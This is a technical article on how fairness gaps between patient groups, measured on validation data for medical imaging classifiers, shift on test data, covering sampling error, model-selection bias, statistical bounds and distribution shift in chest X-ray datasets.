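# Does fairness on a validation set predict fairness on a test set in medical AI?

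## Data splits, subgroup gaps and model selection

A diagnostic AI model takes a patient's image or medical record and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Many of these models work better for some patients than for others. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray models more often missed that a patient had a finding if the patient was female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

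Developers checking a model for fairness normally measure performance separately for each patient group, and they do this twice. They use a validation set while choosing among candidate models, then report the chosen model's performance on a test set of patients who played no part in the choice. The gap between groups often differs between the two sets, so a model that looked fair during development may prove unfair on the test set. Developers may also reject a model as unfair that would have performed fairly on the test set.

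### Training, validation and test splits

Developers divide their patients into three sets. They fit the model on the training split, use the validation split to make the choices that training leaves open, and estimate the final model's performance on the test split. They have to divide the data by patient rather than by image, because two X-rays of the same person look alike and a model trained on one has an advantage on the other. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging, generally used 80% of each two-dimensional dataset for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and kept all of a patient's chest X-rays in one split.

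Four choices typically fall to the validation split:

- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model. Zong and colleagues tried 20 settings per method for every combination of dataset and patient attribute.
- **Stopping point.** Training runs over the data many times, and each pass leaves a slightly different model. In *MEDFAIR*, training stopped once performance in the worst-off group of the validation split had failed to improve for five passes, so a fairness measure was steering the outcome before anyone compared finished models.
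- **Decision threshold.** This is the score at which the model starts calling patients positive. Lotfinia and colleagues set it so that 80% of the validation images with a finding came out positive, and then left it alone for testing.
- **Final model.** The developer compares the finished candidates and keeps one.

Choices made using the validation set suit its patients partly because the choices are good and partly by luck, which is why studies also need a separate test set.

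Held-out patients are especially important for measuring fairness. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and a model that makes no errors in any group has no gap between groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe a review by Zietlow and colleagues of published fairness methods in computer vision, none of which used held-out data to determine error rates.

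The word "validation" has two conflicting meanings in medical AI. In ordinary medical usage, validating a test means confirming that it works. Machine-learning researchers use the word for tuning a model, as does the radiomics checklist *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*. In *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word only for tuning, 74 only for testing and nine for both. The US Food and Drug Administration follows the medical usage. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, advises companies to avoid using "validation" for training and tuning when they apply to market a device. From here on, "validation split" means the data used for tuning.

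The checklist also distinguishes between internal testing, which uses held-out patients from the institutions that supplied the development data, and external testing, which uses patients from other institutions. Kim and colleagues insist on this distinction because a random sample of one hospital's archive shares that hospital's scanners, referral habits and patient mix.

### Measuring performance by group

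Suppose a model has scored 1,000 patients from a large group and 200 from a small one, and the developer has fixed a threshold. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Disease, called positive | Disease, missed | No disease, called positive | No disease, called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 160 | 40 | 120 | 680 |
| Small | 28 | 12 | 32 | 128 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as positive. The model's TPR is 160/200 = 0.80 in the large group and 28/40 = 0.70 in the small group, so its worst-group TPR is 0.70. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as positive, which is 120/800 = 0.15 in the large group and 32/160 = 0.20 in the small group. The fairness gap is the difference between the best and worst groups' rates,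 so this model has a TPR gap of 0.10 and an FPR gap of 0.05. If the model had detected the disease in four more patients in the small group, the TPR gap would be zero.

Both rates depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It can't be calculated from the table because the calculation requires the model's scores.

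A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still have different error rates in each. If it raises every score in one group by the same amount, the order within that group stays the same, and so does its AUROC. But more of the group's patients, both sick and healthy, now clear the shared threshold, so its TPR and FPR both rise. Lotfinia and colleagues found something close to this in 117 chest X-ray models at one hospital. The FPR differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, while the AUROC differed significantly in none, though their test would usually have missed AUROC differences much below 0.08. Still, a developer who selects a model for its small AUROC gap may get one with a large FPR gap.

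A model is well calibrated if its scores match the observed rates of disease. For example, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should have the disease. The model is calibrated across groups if this holds within each group. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the scores would then underestimate the risk of disease.

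Subtracting the worst group's score from the best group's is one way to summarize group results in a single number. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), a paper about language models, lists nine, including the variance across groups, ratios between groups, and the score of the worst group. The important difference is whether a measure reflects the level of performance. The gap between two groups is zero whether both score 0.90 or both score 0.70, while the worst group's score differs between the two cases.

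### Four selection criteria

Models with similar overall performance can have different subgroup gaps, so the choice among them can affect fairness. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained one chest X-ray classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed and with it the order of the training images. For any given finding, overall AUROC varied by at most 0.023 across the 50 models, but the difference in TPR between male and female patients varied by as much as 0.23. Some of the variation in that difference probably comes from the thresholds, which they set separately for each model, but a developer looking only at overall AUROC would not have seen it.

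The rule for choosing a model matters, and four rules are common. The table uses three invented models to show how the rules differ. Its second and third columns give validation AUROCs in a large and a small patient group, respectively.

| Model | Large group | Small group | Gap | Worst group | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.022 |
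| C | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.068 |

**Best overall AUROC** is the conventional rule, and it selects A. The AUROC over all patients compares sick patients with healthy ones both within and across the two groups, so it is not exactly an average of the group values. If nine patients in ten belong to the large group and the disease is equally common in both, 81% of comparisons fall within the large group, 18% are across groups and 1% fall within the small group. A's lead in the large group therefore gives it the higher overall AUROC unless B does much better on the cross-group comparisons, which the example assumes it does not. Zong and colleagues also describe this rule's tendency to favour the model that serves the majority best.

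**Smallest gap** leads to C, whose two groups are exactly equal.

**Best worst-group AUROC on the Pareto front** selects B. One model dominates another if its AUROC is at least as high in every group and strictly higher in at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other candidate dominates. A and B are both on it, since each beats the other in one group, but B dominates C. The developer then picks the model on the front with the highest worst-group AUROC, a method Zong and colleagues call minimax Pareto selection. The Pareto condition only breaks ties. For example, a fourth model with 0.85 in both groups would match B's worst-group value, but the Pareto condition would rule it out.

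**Distance to the optimum**, or DTO, also leads to B. In the version that Zong and colleagues use, the developer takes the best AUROC that any candidate reached in each group, here 0.90 from A and 0.85 from B, as an ideal point, which no single model has to reach. The developer then picks the candidate closest to that point. The table divides each AUROC by the best value for its group before measuring the distance, so B's distance is the square root of (1 − 0.88/0.90)² + (1 − 0.85/0.85)², or 0.022. Without the division, the distances are 0.030, 0.020 and 0.061, in the same order.

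DTO has a second definition, which can rank models differently. Han, Baldwin and Cohn, who proposed DTO for fairness work in *Balancing out Bias* (2021), measured the distance along two other axes, overall accuracy and one minus the gap. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) extends its use to early stopping and model selection. If the three models have overall AUROCs of about 0.89, 0.88 and 0.84, and AUROC replaces accuracy, B still ranks first under this older definition, but C now ranks second, ahead of A. Because the gap is its own axis, C gets credit for equality that benefits neither of its groups. A paper that reports "selection by DTO" should state which definition it uses.

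Researchers often do not say how they selected their models. Of the 17 earlier fairness papers that Zong and colleagues reviewed, five gave no selection rule, three used worst-group performance on the validation split, and one reported the best test result for each measure, which amounts to choosing on the test split. This oracle selection is a useful benchmark for what a perfect rule could achieve, but developers cannot do it for future patients. Zong and colleagues compared three of the rules on real data, but not the rule of choosing the smallest gap, and found that the choice of rule significantly affected results for the worst-off group.

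### Levelling down

Model C is the fairest of the three if judged by its gap, but it serves both groups worse than Model B does. Its AUROC is 0.04 lower for the large group and 0.01 lower for the small group. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that using equality measures to select models can lead directly to levelling down. Their example is a system for predicting lung cancer that underestimates the risk of Black patients. A developer can first move some borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable and a gap still remains. The only way left to close it is to move some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which misses more cancers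 among them without helping Black patients. Readers cannot distinguish the second step from the first if a report gives only the gap.

However, whether C counts as levelling down depends on which other models are available. Compared with A alone, C gives the small group 0.02 more and the large group 0.06 less, an ordinary trade that some people would accept. C is indefensible because B is also a candidate. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis* that worst-group selection has a similar weakness, because the "fairest" model is only the fairest of those somebody chose to train.

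Zong and colleagues would still give priority to gaps between groups where patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds, because one group's advantage is another's loss. For diagnosis, where a correct answer for one patient does not disadvantage another, they prefer the worst-group standard. Lay people may not favor either standard. Forde and colleagues discuss a survey in which people chose among three skin cancer models. The first was 99% accurate for men and 89% for women, the second 92% for men and 90% for women, and the third 86% for both. Respondents overwhelmingly called the first the fairest, apparently because its overall accuracy was highest. Forde and colleagues reply that if the disease were breast cancer, the extra percentage point for women might well make the second model better.

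### Why the test gap differs from the validation gap

Say the developer picks B, with its validation gap of 0.03, and the test split then gives a gap of 0.07. To see what could have happened, it helps to separate the gap in a particular split from the true gap, meaning the gap the model would show with unlimited patients from the same population. The measured gap is the true gap plus a sampling error, in both splits. Subtracting one from the other gives

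test gap − validation gap = (true test gap − true validation gap) + (test error − validation error).

This equation is true by definition, whatever the cause of the change. The first bracket is zero if both splits are random draws from one population, as in an ordinary internal test, but it can take any value if the test patients come from another hospital. In the example, B's true gap could be 0.05 in both places, with a sampling error of −0.02 in validation and +0.02 in testing. Or there could be no sampling error, and the true gap rose from 0.03 to 0.07. We cannot distinguish these cases from one pair of numbers, yet the first calls for more patients and the second for a different model or a different place to use it.

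The errors do not average out to zero, partly because the gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can never be negative. A model that serves all groups equally will therefore nearly always show some gap in a finite sample. In Lotfinia and colleagues' models, the median race gap in AUROC at one hospital was 0.060, and the median gap expected from chance alone was 0.046. Chance gaps shrink as splits grow, so a validation split half the size of the test split will tend to show the larger gap even when nothing else differs.

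When a developer selects the model with the smallest validation gap, the test gap tends to be larger. The selected model is likely to be one for which random error in the validation estimate made the gap look smaller, and that error does not carry over to new patients. The same bias affects whatever metric the developer selects on. Choosing by worst-group AUROC inflates the validation estimate of worst-group AUROC, while choosing by overall AUROC distorts the gap only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

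When some of the diagnoses used as labels are wrong, both the validation and test sets measure how well the model agrees with the labels rather than how accurately it diagnoses patients. If the same errors occur in both sets, the validation gap can predict the test gap perfectly while both differ from the true gap in diagnostic accuracy between subgroups.

### MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

That last problem matters for the two public chest X-ray collections used in much of the research on this question. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital in California. After dropping images without recorded age, sex or race, Zong and colleagues had 370,955 images from MIMIC-CXR and 222,793 from CheXpert.

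In both collections, software read the reports that radiologists had written during care and marked each finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Users decide how to treat the last two categories. Lotfinia and colleagues counted "not mentioned" as absent and left out the uncertain images. A radiologist relabelled part of CheXpert for a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that label errors were much more common in some patient groups than in others.

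CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from different hospitals, so a model trained on one can be tested externally on the other. Their patient populations differ greatly. In the data that Zong and colleagues used, about 90% of CheXpert images showed some abnormality, for both white and non-white patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 65% for white patients and 52% for non-white patients.

The racial groups being compared can also differ between datasets. Lotfinia and colleagues took race from hospital records, using the most frequent entry for MIMIC-CXR patients with several admissions. Their CheXpert test split had 9,810 patients, of whom 515 were recorded as Black and none as Hispanic or Latino, while their MIMIC-CXR test split had 552 Hispanic or Latino patients. The "race gap" is therefore the spread among four groups in MIMIC-CXR but only three in CheXpert.

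## Statistical theory: sampling error and selection among many models

Suppose a hospital randomly divides its patients into validation and test sets, every recorded diagnosis is correct, and the developer has trained a single model and fixed its threshold. The model's true fairness gap is then the same in both sets, so any change in the measured gap comes from sampling error. Simple formulas give the likely size of that change.

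### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its sampling error. For a TPR of p measured on n patients with the disease, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Two groups contain different patients, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

SE of the TPR gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If a model's true TPR is 0.80 in both groups, and the validation split has 1,000 diseased patients from the large group and 100 from the small one, the standard error of the measured TPR is 0.013 in the large group and 0.040 in the small group, which gives 0.042 for the gap. If the test split has different patients but the same group sizes, the variances of the two gaps add, so the difference between the validation gap and the test gap has a standard error of √2 × 0.042, or about 0.059. A change of 0.11 is therefore unremarkable, since chance alone produces one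 at least that large in about one in 16 pairs of splits.

The gap here is the large group's TPR minus the small group's, so it can be negative. A move from +0.05 to −0.06 is a change of 0.11, but a report that gives only the best group's TPR minus the worst's would show 0.05 and then 0.06, and the model would look stable. The two ways of reporting agree when the true gap is well above its standard error, because the sign then rarely flips.

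Nearly all of the sampling error in the TPR gap comes from the small group. Raising the large group from 1,000 diseased patients to 10,000 only lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.042 to 0.040, while raising the small group from 100 to 200 lowers it to 0.031. Only patients with the disease count towards a TPR, so if 5% of patients have the disease, the developer needs 2,000 patients from the small group to get 100 who count.

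### The standard error of an AUROC

AUROC needs a different formula because it compares pairs of patients, and each patient appears in many pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the variance of an AUROC of θ, measured on a patients with the disease and h without it, as

Var = [θ(1 − θ) + (a − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (a × h)

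Q₁ is the probability that the model scores two random diseased patients both above one random healthy patient. Q₂ is the probability that it scores one random diseased patient above two random healthy ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution hardly affects the result, and they suggested approximating them as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.044 with 40 diseased and 40 healthy patients, and 0.036 with 60 of each.

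If each group in the earlier example also has four healthy patients for every diseased one, and the true AUROC is 0.85 in both groups, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.025 in the small group and 0.008 in the large group. The AUROC gap then has a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.042 for the TPR gap on the same diseased patients. Even an unlimited number of healthy patients would only lower the small group's standard error to 0.024, because that group would still have only 100 diseased patients.

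Many small groups have too few patients to detect a real AUROC gap. By Hanley and McNeil's calculations, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires 463 diseased and 463 healthy patients in each group. The formula assumes that observations are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that it may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. The same may be true when one patient contributes several X-rays.

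These formulas help interpret an early result on CheXpert. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize five findings and compared its AUROC for male and female patients. For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, the gap was 0.000 on the training split, 0.006 on validation and 0.088 on test. Penalizing unfairness during training often widened the test gap further, and they concluded that large networks overfit to fairness objectives.

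The test split had only 234 images. If 20 images of each sex showed consolidation and the AUROC was 0.85, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the observed gap of 0.088 is close to what chance would produce. The splits also differed in how they were labelled. Radiologists labelled the test images, while software labelled the rest. The AUROC for consolidation rose from 0.69 on validation to 0.81 on test for women, and from 0.68 to 0.90 for men. The near-zero training gaps support part of the conclusion, because they left the penalties almost nothing to reduce, but the test gaps are too noisy to show which penalties helped or hurt.

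### Why the largest-minus-smallest gap is too big on average

Sampling error has probably raised the score of the group that does best in a split and lowered the score of the group that does worst, so the measured gap overstates the true gap on average. In the running example, where the true TPR gap is zero, the average measured gap is 0.034. It would be 0.037 for a model with a true gap of 0.02, and 0.081 for one with a true gap of 0.08. The bias is therefore largest for the fairest models, where it makes a small true gap hard to distinguish from no gap.

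More groups make the bias larger. If the true TPR is 0.80 in every group and each group has 100 diseased patients, the expected gap from chance alone is 0.045 with two groups, 0.082 with four and 0.123 with ten. Dividing the same patients into more groups also leaves fewer in each, which increases the bias further. With 1,000 diseased patients in total, the expected gap rises from 0.02 with two groups of 500 to 0.12 with ten groups of 100. A model can therefore look less fair by age band than by sex only because there are more age bands.

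In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups. Six common summaries of group differences, including the largest-minus-smallest gap, the ratio of largest to smallest, and the variance, were all too high on average. Lum and colleagues worry that developers who trust an inflated gap will retrain a model with fairness constraints it doesn't need and make it worse for everyone.

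The variance is the easiest of the six to correct. The expected variance of the measured results is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error, so subtracting the second term removes the bias. Lum and colleagues found that confidence intervals from the usual method, the bootstrap, can still miss the true variance. The bootstrap recalculates a statistic on many random resamples of the same patients. The measured group results already contain sampling error, and each resample adds more. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups averaging 50 people, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction. After both errors were subtracted, the intervals contained the true variance between 93% and 99.7% of the time across four scenarios.

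They also applied this double correction to a model that predicts income from US census records. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. However, the method corrects the variance rather than the largest-minus-smallest gap, and a developer cannot tell from a variance which group is worst off.

### How well validation gaps should predict test gaps

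The analysis so far has considered a single model. A developer choosing among many wants to know whether the candidates with small fairness gaps on the validation set will also have small gaps on the test set. That depends on how the two gaps correlate across models.

Let g be a candidate's true gap. Its validation gap is g + e and its test gap is g + f, where e and f are sampling errors. Assume for now that the errors are independent of each other, of g, and of the other candidates' errors. The only thing that the validation gap and the test gap then share is g, so their covariance is the variance of g. If both splits are the same size, each measured gap has a variance equal to the variance of g plus the error variance. Dividing the covariance by this total gives

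expected correlation = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the candidates' true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the sampling error is 0.042 as before, the expected correlation between validation and test gaps is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.00176), or about 0.19. Researchers who found a correlation this weak might conclude that fairness does not carry over to new patients, even though every model's true gap was the same in both splits.

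The figure also slightly understates how informative the validation split is, because noise in the test gap lowers it too. Developers care about the true gap, and its correlation with the validation gap is the square root of 0.19, or 0.43, which is still weak. If the candidates' true gaps average 0.08 and one of them shows a validation gap of zero, the best estimate of its true gap is 0.065, since only 19% of its apparent advantage is likely to be real.

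The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic, however, because developers score all their candidates on the same patients. If the small group happens to include many hard cases, every candidate's gap goes up, but an error that shifts all the gaps equally does not change their order. For example, if two models each detect 80 of the 100 diseased patients in the small group, and each finds five patients the other misses, they disagree on only ten patients. The difference between their TPRs then has a standard error of 0.032. It would be 0.057 if developers had scored the two models on separate sets of patients.

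The same holds for AUROC. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), adjusts for the correlation between two AUROCs measured on the same patients, which reduces the standard error of their difference. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82, a study needs 2,807 diseased and 2,807 healthy patients if the correlation between the two tests' results is 0.3, but only 909 of each if it is 0.8.

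The correlation formula includes only the error specific to each model, not the error the models share. The table shows the effect for candidates whose true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02. The last column assumes that every pair of candidates disagrees on 10% of the diseased patients in each group, as in the example above.

| Diseased patients per split (small group / large group) | Standard error of the gap | Expected correlation, independent errors | Expected correlation, shared patients |
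|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 250 | 0.084 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100 / 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 400 / 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 1,600 / 16,000 | 0.010 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

However, models that make nearly the same mistakes also tend to have nearly the same true gaps, so the true differences between them may shrink along with the error in comparing them. Shared errors also cancel only when models are ranked, so the chosen model's measured gap still changes between splits with a standard error of 0.059. A developer can therefore correctly identify the fairest candidate and be badly wrong about how fair it is.

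Even the ranking is reliable only if the gaps keep their sign. Suppose model A has a true gap of 0.02 and model B has a true gap of 0.06, both in favour of the large group. If a shared error lowers both measurements by 0.06, the measured gaps are −0.04 for A and 0.00 for B. A developer who compares only the sizes of the measured gaps will pick B, which is less fair.

### Selection optimism

The more candidates a developer compares, the more the selected model's validation gap is likely to understate its true gap. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true gap of 0.08, measured with independent standard errors of 0.042. In about four such searches out of five, the candidate with the smallest validation gap will measure below 0.01 by chance. Its expected gap on the test split is still 0.08, so the developer would probably see the gap grow even though the model had not changed.

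The effect is smaller when the candidate models make many of the same errors. If they disagree on 10% of diseased patients, as before, the smallest validation gap averages about 0.03 instead of nearly zero, which is still 0.05 below the true gap.

Selection helps somewhat when candidates differ in their true gaps. If errors are again independent and the true gaps average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the fairest of 50 candidates has a true gap of about 0.035. The candidate with the smallest validation gap will again have a measured gap of about zero, but its true gap will be about 0.065, slightly better than average and much worse than the fairest candidate's. Training 1,000 candidates instead of 50 would not lower the chosen model's expected true gap, because its measured gap would still be about zero. Using four times as many validation patients would lower it to about 0.05.

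*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this problem by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of repeating an analysis until something looks statistically significant. The paper focuses on US discrimination law, under which a firm can be liable for using a model when a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes equally well. Firms therefore have a reason to search many models for a fair one, and through bad faith or carelessness they can end up with a model that is fair only on the data they used for the search.

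In their demonstration, they trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston to reduce the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair type on average, with a difference of 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On its best division, the difference was 6.7 points, and it was the fairest of the four. A firm that reported only that division could therefore present the least fair type of model as the fairest. In a German credit dataset, the difference for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points and was 0.8 on its best division. The experiment does not isolate sampling error, though, because each division changed the training data as well as the test data.

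Developers can also search over patient attributes and fairness measures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes people adding or removing attributes until no unfairness appears, or trying measures until one looks good. As with models, each attribute or measure tried is another chance for a lucky result.

How long should an honest developer keep searching? Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a stopping problem. The expected gain from training one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the expected improvement if it does. They prove an upper limit on the probability that holds however the developer decides when to stop. After t models, with confidence 1 − α, the probability is at most

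1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

For 50 models and 95% confidence, this is 0.13. The improvement cannot be larger than the best gap measured so far, so if that gap is 0.02, one more model would improve it by at most 0.0026 on average. The developer decides in advance the smallest average improvement that would justify another model, and stops once this limit falls below it.

Hays and colleagues tested logistic regression and tree-based models on credit, employment and housing data. They found that the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. They did not test deep networks on medical images, where gaps may vary more between training runs.

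Their theorem assumes that each model is an independent draw from a training procedure fixed in advance. A developer who adjusts the settings after seeing earlier results breaks that assumption. The theorem also assumes that the chosen model's optimism, meaning its true gap minus its measured gap, does not shrink as the search continues. This second assumption is reasonable for ordinary sampling error. Even when the theorem shows that more searching is pointless, the chosen model may still be unfair. In the example of 50 models with true gaps of 0.08, a developer would correctly stop searching and still have a model with a gap of 0.08.

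### Generalization bounds for group fairness

Generalization bounds are theorems that put an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to build it. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for group fairness. Its opening experiment compared ordinary training with three fairness methods on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. The gap between men and women was always larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there was little training data. Some fairness methods increased this difference between training and new data, in certain cases doubling it.

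Their basic bound depends on two quantities. The first is the mutual information between the trained model and its training data, which measures how much the model depends on which people were in the sample. The second is the sum 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when the groups are equal. With 1,000 people and the same mutual information, a 900–100 split makes the bound about 2.7 times as large as an even split. The theorem assumes independent draws from one population, model outputs between 0 and 1, and two groups.

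The bound concerns training data, but it can also be applied to validation data, because choosing a model is another way of fitting to a sample. A choice among 50 fixed candidates can carry at most ln 50, or about 3.9, nats of information about the validation patients. With 100 diseased patients in one group and 1,000 in the other, the basic bound then limits the expected optimism in the TPR gap to about 0.5. This limit is too loose to be useful, since the optimism in the earlier example was about 0.08. It is loose because the bound assumes that replacing any patient could change the gap as much as swapping a patient in one group for a patient in the other.

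Laakom and colleagues also derive sharper bounds and report that they are tight in experiments on COMPAS and census data. For validation splits of ordinary size, a cruder calculation gives a tighter limit than the basic bound. If the errors are roughly normal with standard error s, the expected optimism from choosing among K models is at most s√(2 ln K), which is 0.117 for 50 models and a standard error of 0.042. This limit grows very slowly with the number of models but in direct proportion to the standard error, so the size of the smallest group matters much more than whether the developer tried 50 candidates or 100.

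### High-confidence guarantees from separate data

Another approach is to check the selected model on patients who played no part in selecting it, because the data used for selection give an optimistic estimate of its fairness. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind. The user sets the largest acceptable gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions and a tolerated probability of exceeding it, say 5%. The method divides the data in two, uses one part to choose a candidate model, and uses the other to calculate an upper confidence limit for the candidate's gap. If the limit is below the acceptable gap, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

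Luo and colleagues test a representation, a set of features computed from the raw data on which other people will build their own models, so the guarantee has to cover the least fair model anyone could build. To find it, they train an adversary, a model that predicts the protected attribute from the features, and measure the gap in its predictions. The proof assumes that this adversary is the best possible one, but in practice it is only as good as its training. Someone testing a single finished diagnostic model needs neither the adversary nor this assumption.

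*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which takes two precautions. If a candidate fails, the method does not try another on the same held-out data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair candidate pass by luck. While searching for a candidate, it also doubles the width of its confidence intervals, because repeated use of the same data makes the results look more certain than they are.

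Such tests need a lot of patients. The 2025 method pairs one person from each group, so the smaller group limits the number of independent pairs. With 100 pairs and TPRs of 0.80, a 95% interval based on Student's t-test extends about 0.11 either side of the measured gap. The t-test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the values are bounded, but its interval extends 0.27 either side. A developer with 100 diseased patients in the small group therefore could not certify a TPR gap below 0.10 with either method, even if the measured gap were zero. Using all 1,000 patients in the large group instead of 100 would narrow the t-test interval to about 0.08 either side, just enough to certify a gap below 0.10 if the measured gap is below 0.02.

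The guarantee is that the whole procedure will return an unfair model at most 5% of the time, counting attempts that return no model as successes. The share of returned models that are unfair can be much higher. Suppose that 90% of a developer's candidates are unfair, and that 5% of the unfair candidates and half of the fair ones pass the test. Then 4.5% of all attempts produce an unfair model and 5% produce a fair one, so nearly half of the models that pass are unfair. The guarantee also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the held-out ones, so passing the test at one hospital does not guarantee fairness for patients at another.

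## Theory of distribution shift and label errors

Sampling error can fully explain a change in the fairness gap only if the validation and test patients come from the same population. If they come from different populations, the model's true gap may also change, in which case adding patients will not make the two measurements agree. Errors in the recorded diagnoses can also distort the measured gap, even when the model and the population stay the same.

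### When splits differ in distribution

When a developer assigns patients to splits at random, age, disease severity, scanner type and even the rate of wrong diagnoses differ between the splits only by chance, both overall and within each patient group. The formulas for sampling error already cover these differences.

They do not cover splits that follow some other rule. A split by date can separate patients seen before a change of scanner or diagnostic criteria from those seen after it. A split by hospital usually changes the patients, the equipment and the record-keeping at once.

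Developers may also reserve the patients with the most reliable labels for testing. In CSpineSeg, a public collection of neck MRI scans from Duke University, radiologists checked the outlines of bones and discs on about 40% of the scans, and software alone drew the rest. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) reports that scans were selected for expert labelling by enrolment order rather than at random, and that the two sets differ modestly in race and age. Testing only on the expert-labelled scans would therefore change the mix of patients as well as the quality of the labels.

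### Four kinds of shift

How a distribution shift affects subgroup results depends on which part of the data has changed. Researchers describe this with causal diagrams, where arrows run from cause to effect. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the appearance of the image, so the basic diagram is disease → image. In prediction, the arrow tends to run from the patient's features to the outcome, as when high blood pressure contributes to a later heart attack.

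*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses such diagrams to compare patient groups. The same reasoning works for comparing one group across two splits, as long as the model and its threshold stay fixed. Below, an arrow from "split" stands for whatever differs between the validation and test patients.

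In a prevalence shift, the disease is more common in one split but looks the same in both (split → disease → image). Many papers call this label shift, although it has nothing to do with wrong labels. TPR is calculated only from diseased patients and FPR only from healthy ones, so changing the ratio of diseased to healthy patients does not affect TPR, FPR or AUROC. It does change the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are correct. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, PPV is 0.47 at 10% prevalence and 0.84 at 40%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that accuracy, the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient also change with prevalence, and that accuracy and F1 are among the most widely used measures in medical image analysis. Calibration and tuned decision rules may also need adjusting.

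Abnormal images are much more common in CheXpert than in MIMIC-CXR. If this were the only difference between the two hospitals, a model's TPR and AUROC gaps would be the same at both. But a hospital that images mostly sick patients probably also sees different stages of disease.

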